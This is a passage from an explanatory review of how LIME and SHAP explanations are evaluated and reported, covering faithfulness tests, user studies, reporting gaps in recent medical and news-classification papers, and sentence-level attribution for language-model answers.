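For real models, researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare with, so they measure something else, such as how well the explanation reproduces the model's output. On this measure, *Explainability in action* reports scores of 0.79 to 0.89 for LIME and 1.000 for SHAP across four healthcare datasets. SHAP's perfect score is guaranteed, because its version for decision trees always produces feature scores that add up to the model's output. Moving 0.10 from age to income would leave the total unchanged, so a perfect score doesn't show that each feature got the right share.

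For diabetic eye disease, the probabilities from LIME's surrogate matched the model's fairly well, with a score of 0.83, but the surrogate gave the same yes-or-no decision as the model for only 54% of patients. This can happen when many patients are close to the cut-off, where a small error in the probability reverses the decision.

Another option is to check whether LIME and SHAP agree. In *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, the rank correlation between them was 0.83 for a random forest but 0.24 for a single decision tree. The low correlation doesn't show which method was wrong, or whether either was, and the high one could reflect a shared error, since both methods can query the model on unrealistic combinations of features.

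A third test is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that such tests have severe limitations as measures of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. They also need a rule for what replaces the removed features. In the earlier husky example, the same explanation could look poor if the replacement is average colours and excellent if it is black.

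### What people do with explanations

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people choose between two models. One was the classifier of online posts described earlier, which relied on words such as "Posting". The researchers trained the other after removing many of those words.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
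| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on the original test set would have picked the worse classifier. The researchers recruited crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning, 100 for each version of the experiment. The workers saw six posts with explanations of at most six words from each classifier, and most picked the better classifier.

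Participants did best with LIME, but a simpler method that deletes words one by one also worked well. No group saw the posts without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped. It does show that people can recognize "Posting" as a bad reason for a religious classification. People can do that even when the weights are inaccurate, and a flaw in a credit model may be much harder to recognize.

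In a follow-up, workers marked words in LIME's explanations that the worse classifier should ignore. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes altogether, the retrained classifiers were noticeably more accurate on the new web pages. This is stronger evidence of a practical benefit because the researchers measured accuracy on data the workers had never seen. But the experiment again used text rather than tabular data.

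Recent comparisons of LIME with SHAP often rely on ratings. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), a study of whether language models can judge explanations, LIME was rated the least faithful of five methods, 2.23 points below SHAP. *ProfileXAI* (2025) reports a gap of only about 0.2 points in perceived quality. A rater who sees an explanation but can't query the model can't check whether the explanation is faithful, so these ratings may reflect how convincing the explanations sound.

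Preference and confidence are also poor measures of whether explanations improve decisions. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) lists a comparison of LIME, SHAP and other methods with 161 non-experts and three machine-learning experts. The comparison measured whether the explanations seemed sensible, which ones people preferred, how confident they felt and how long the methods took to run. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a case where people's trust in a system did not lead to more accurate final decisions. A more informative experiment on tabular data would be to plant a known flaw in a credit model and count how many people find it with LIME, with SHAP and with no explanation.

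## How recent studies use and report LIME

The number of samples, the kernel width, the fill colour and the supplied table can all change a LIME explanation, so readers of a published explanation need to know them. The closest thing to an audit of how researchers report these choices is the survey by Knab and colleagues. It concludes that LIME research has no established best-practice standard, but it covers modified versions of LIME rather than ordinary uses. *The application of eXplainable artificial intelligence in studying cognition*, a review of a neighbouring field, found it unclear whether the explanations in the studies it reviewed could be reproduced.

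LIME may be less common in medicine than its citation count suggests. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies, of which 13 used an explanation tool. All 13 used SHAP, and only one also used LIME. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* suggests that LIME's instability may partly explain why SHAP is more popular in that field.

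### Four publications from 2026

Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, explained five models that use blood tests to sort people into donors and three stages of liver disease. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, compared three neural networks that classify CT scans for lung cancer. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, explained two networks that classify news articles. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* uses heart-disease records to teach clinical researchers how to read explanations.

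| | Hepatitis C records | Lung scans | News articles | Heart-disease records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version of LIME | Python library 0.2.0.1, for tables | Python library, for images; version number not reported | Text version; package not reported | "LIME-style", in R; package not reported |
| Data supplied | Training rows plus artificial patients | None needed | None needed | Not reported |
| Samples per explanation | 5,000 | 1,000 | About 1,000 | Not reported |
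| Kernel width | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Repeated LIME runs | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mentions instability | Yes | No | In general terms | Yes |

Four publications are too few to show how common these omissions are, but they do show what a reader loses.

### What the details reveal, and what their absence leaves open

The hepatitis study clearly reports the data it supplied to LIME. Only 12% of the 615 people had liver disease, so Alalawi balanced the training set with SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by blending real ones. The class sizes imply a table of 1,728 rows, with three quarters in the disease groups, which were built from 60 real patients. LIME took its statistics from this table, so its weights compare each patient with a mostly ill population, whereas the original rows would have given a mostly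 healthy one.

Alalawi acknowledges that repeated runs can rank features differently, and compares LIME's top five features with SHAP's in response. The lists shared between one and four features. Two random lists of five from 12 features would share about two, so logistic regression's average of 2.5 is weak agreement, while the random forest's average of 4 is much better. But SHAP's list summarized many patients and LIME's explained one, so the lists could differ even if neither method varied between runs. A close match also doesn't show that a second LIME run would give the same list.

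Repeating LIME would have answered that question. Each explanation took about 0.07 seconds, so generating all 20 explanations 50 times would take about 70 seconds. The study did repeat its accuracy tests with five random seeds.

The missing repeats affect the lung-cancer study's main conclusion. The three networks' predictions correlated at about 0.99, but their LIME explanations correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reach nearly identical diagnoses through fundamentally different visual reasoning. They removed one source of disagreement by using the same patches for every network.

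However, they give no correlation between two runs on the same network. Suppose it were 0.43, the average Telnoff and colleagues found for quickshift patches on scanned documents. Two networks that relied on the same patches would then have a correlation of about 0.43 if LIME made separate random draws for each. A result of 0.25 would still suggest a difference between the networks, but a much smaller one. If repeated runs had a correlation of 0.9, the conclusion would be much stronger because noise would explain very little of the disagreement.

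The news study used about 1,000 samples for articles of up to 750 words, whereas in Burger and colleagues' tests, explanations of film reviews became more stable above about 4,000 samples. Siwek and colleagues fixed the random seeds and report no runs with other seeds.

They replaced the words each method ranked highest, one by one, and scored the method by the average drop in the model's probability. For one network, LIME scored 0.440 and integrated gradients 0.441, too close to rank without repeated runs. For the other, LIME scored 0.616 and SHAP 0.528. SHAP used only 100 altered versions of each article, while LIME used 1,000, so the gap may reflect the number of queries rather than the method. The researchers conclude that the methods perform similarly within each network.

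The heart-disease example explains one patient's prediction with both SHAP and LIME. Chest pain type lowered the predicted risk by 0.15 according to SHAP but by 0.02 according to LIME. The two methods make different comparisons, so some difference is normal. Without LIME's settings or a second run, a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from the comparison and how much from chance. The text does warn that small changes in sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient.

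Alotaibi, Alnajrani and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Ensemble-Based Machine Learning Models for Detecting the Presence of Cirrhosis*, warned that LIME can produce many explanations for the same prediction. However, they showed only one explanation for each of two patients and reported no LIME settings.

### What pathology researchers recommend

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 studies of models that analyse digital images of tissue. It recommends that LIME users report the kernel width, the segmentation strategy (how LIME divides the image into patches) and the sampling parameters. It also recommends repeating LIME and measuring the rank correlation between runs.

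The kernel width determines how far from the original image the explanation reaches. Readers can't assume a standard value, because there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing one, according to *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024). In that paper's simulation, narrower kernels recovered the known structure more clearly, but with real data nobody knows the structure in advance. The width is also hard to interpret without knowing the distance measure, as Tan and colleagues' results with straight-line distance showed.

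The segmentation strategy determines which image patches LIME uses as features. Knowing it lets a reader check whether the patches follow recognizable tissue or cut across it, and how many weights LIME had to estimate. A thousand samples may be plenty for 16 patches but too few for 200.

Sampling parameters include the number of samples and the random seed, which let someone else repeat the run. They should also include what replaces the hidden patches. Innani and colleagues advise against solid colours, which don't look like tissue. They suggest blurring the region, filling it with neighbouring tissue, or varying its colour the way different stains would.

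The other items describe how the explanation was made, while the rank correlation measures how stable it is. Reporting the rank correlation would have given the lung-cancer study the baseline it lacks.

These recommendations are for images, but they adapt easily to tables, with the bins in place of the patches and the supplied table in place of the fill. Reporting the package and its version also helps, because readers can then look up the defaults. For example, if the hepatitis study used the default kernel width, its 12 columns imply a width of 2.6.

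Innani and colleagues recommend LIME for closed commercial models, but they also want researchers to report a gradient-based method alongside any method that alters the input. Someone who can only query a model can't compute its gradients. They could instead compare LIME with another method that hides regions, although both might mislead in the same way.

According to the same review, neither the US Food and Drug Administration nor Europe's CE-marking system specifies how much evidence about explanations is enough. The researchers call for a standard reporting template like those for medical prediction models.

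### Explaining a language model's answer

Outsiders usually can't obtain a large language model's training data, but they can change its prompt. Suppose someone gives a model a 20-sentence company report and asks whether sales rose, and the model answers, "Sales rose by 4%." They can look for the sentences that led to that answer by treating sentences much as LIME treats words.

1. It deletes a random selection of sentences from the report.
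2. It gives the shortened prompt to the model and scores how much the response has changed.
3. It repeats this for many random selections.
4. It fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which sentences were present.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a version of LIME for prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences. This version gives more weight to altered prompts that are closer to the original and fits a linear model with Lasso. Using sentences instead of words leaves far fewer features, but a 20-sentence prompt still has more than a million possible subsets of sentences.

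*ContextCite* (2024) also fits a sparse linear surrogate to prompts with missing sources, such as documents supplied with a question. Unlike LIME, it fits one surrogate to all the altered prompts without giving more weight to those near the original. It reports that such a surrogate is often faithful.

The width of LIME's kernel matters when a prompt contains the same information twice. Suppose two sentences both state the sales figure, and the model gives the answer if either is present. If the kernel is so narrow that LIME only counts prompts with one sentence missing, deleting either sentence changes nothing and both get a weight of zero. If LIME counts all sampled prompts equally and each sentence has a 50% chance of being present, both get a weight of 0.5. The zero weights correctly show that neither sentence is necessary, and the 0.5 weights correctly show that either is enough.

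### What replaces the probability

A spam filter gives LIME a probability to predict, but a language model returns text. One solution is to keep the original answer fixed and calculate how likely the model would be to write it after each shortened prompt. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) sets out this procedure, using the log-odds of the answer as the score:

score = log[p / (1 − p)]

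Here p is the probability that the model writes the whole original answer. The logarithm matters because p is the product of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). If an answer has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, p is about 0.000014. If deleting a sentence lowers each probability to 0.7, p falls to about 0.00000002. A formula fitted to the raw probabilities would barely reflect this drop. The log-odds, however, fall from about −11 to −18.

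This method needs the model's probabilities for a given text, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. The same paper's main method, AT2, needs even more access to the model, because it removes a source by setting the model's attention to that source to zero. AT2 also uses a collection of example prompts to learn how much each part of the attention mechanism matters, so it needs example data, though not the language model's own training data.

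The other solution is to let the model answer each altered prompt and measure how far the new answer is from the original. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) extends SMILE in this way, using the Wasserstein distance between the two answers as the score. It gives more weight to altered prompts that are closer in meaning to the original, then fits a linear formula. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* applies the same approach to models that edit images according to written instructions.

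A distance is never negative, so it shows how much a word changes the answer but not whether the word supports that answer. If deleting a sentence changes the answer from "Sales rose by 4%" to "Revenue increased by 4%", the score also depends on whether the distance measure counts the two answers as having the same meaning.

### Randomness in the model's own answers

Language models often choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This adds a source of noise to LIME that is absent with an ordinary classifier, which normally gives the same output for the same input.

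Scoring a fixed answer by its log-odds avoids most of this noise, because the model doesn't have to write anything new. Chance still affects which answer the explanation is about. If the model had written "Sales fell" on another attempt, an explanation of that answer might point to different sentences.

When the model writes a new answer each time, random differences between answers affect every score. If two answers to the same full prompt are 0.20 apart on average, and deleting one sentence raises the average distance to 0.25, most of the 0.25 comes from sampling rather than the deletion. If sampling adds about the same distance for every altered prompt, the constant term in the linear formula absorbs it. Random variation around that average still makes the weights noisier. Running the full prompt several times shows how large this variation is.

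More queries reduce the noise, but it matters how the user spends them. Suppose the explainer uses n altered prompts and averages the scores of m answers to each, for a total of N = n × m queries. The variance of each weight is then roughly proportional to

(a + b/m) / n = (a × m + b) / N

where a measures how badly a linear formula fits the model's behaviour and b measures the noise from the model's random answers. For a fixed N, the variance is lowest when m is 1. It is therefore better to try a new altered prompt than to ask the same one again, unless the prompt is so short that the explainer has already tried every version.

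If the service allows it, a user can instead make the model always choose the most likely next token. This removes most of the randomness, but the explanation then describes the model under that setting, and other people may use a different one.

*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* compares word scores for an image-editing model across three repetitions of the whole explanation. This measures the total noise but doesn't show how much comes from the choice of altered prompts and how much from the model's own sampling. To separate the two, a user can keep the same altered prompts and run the model on them again. Any change in the word scores then comes from the model's sampling.
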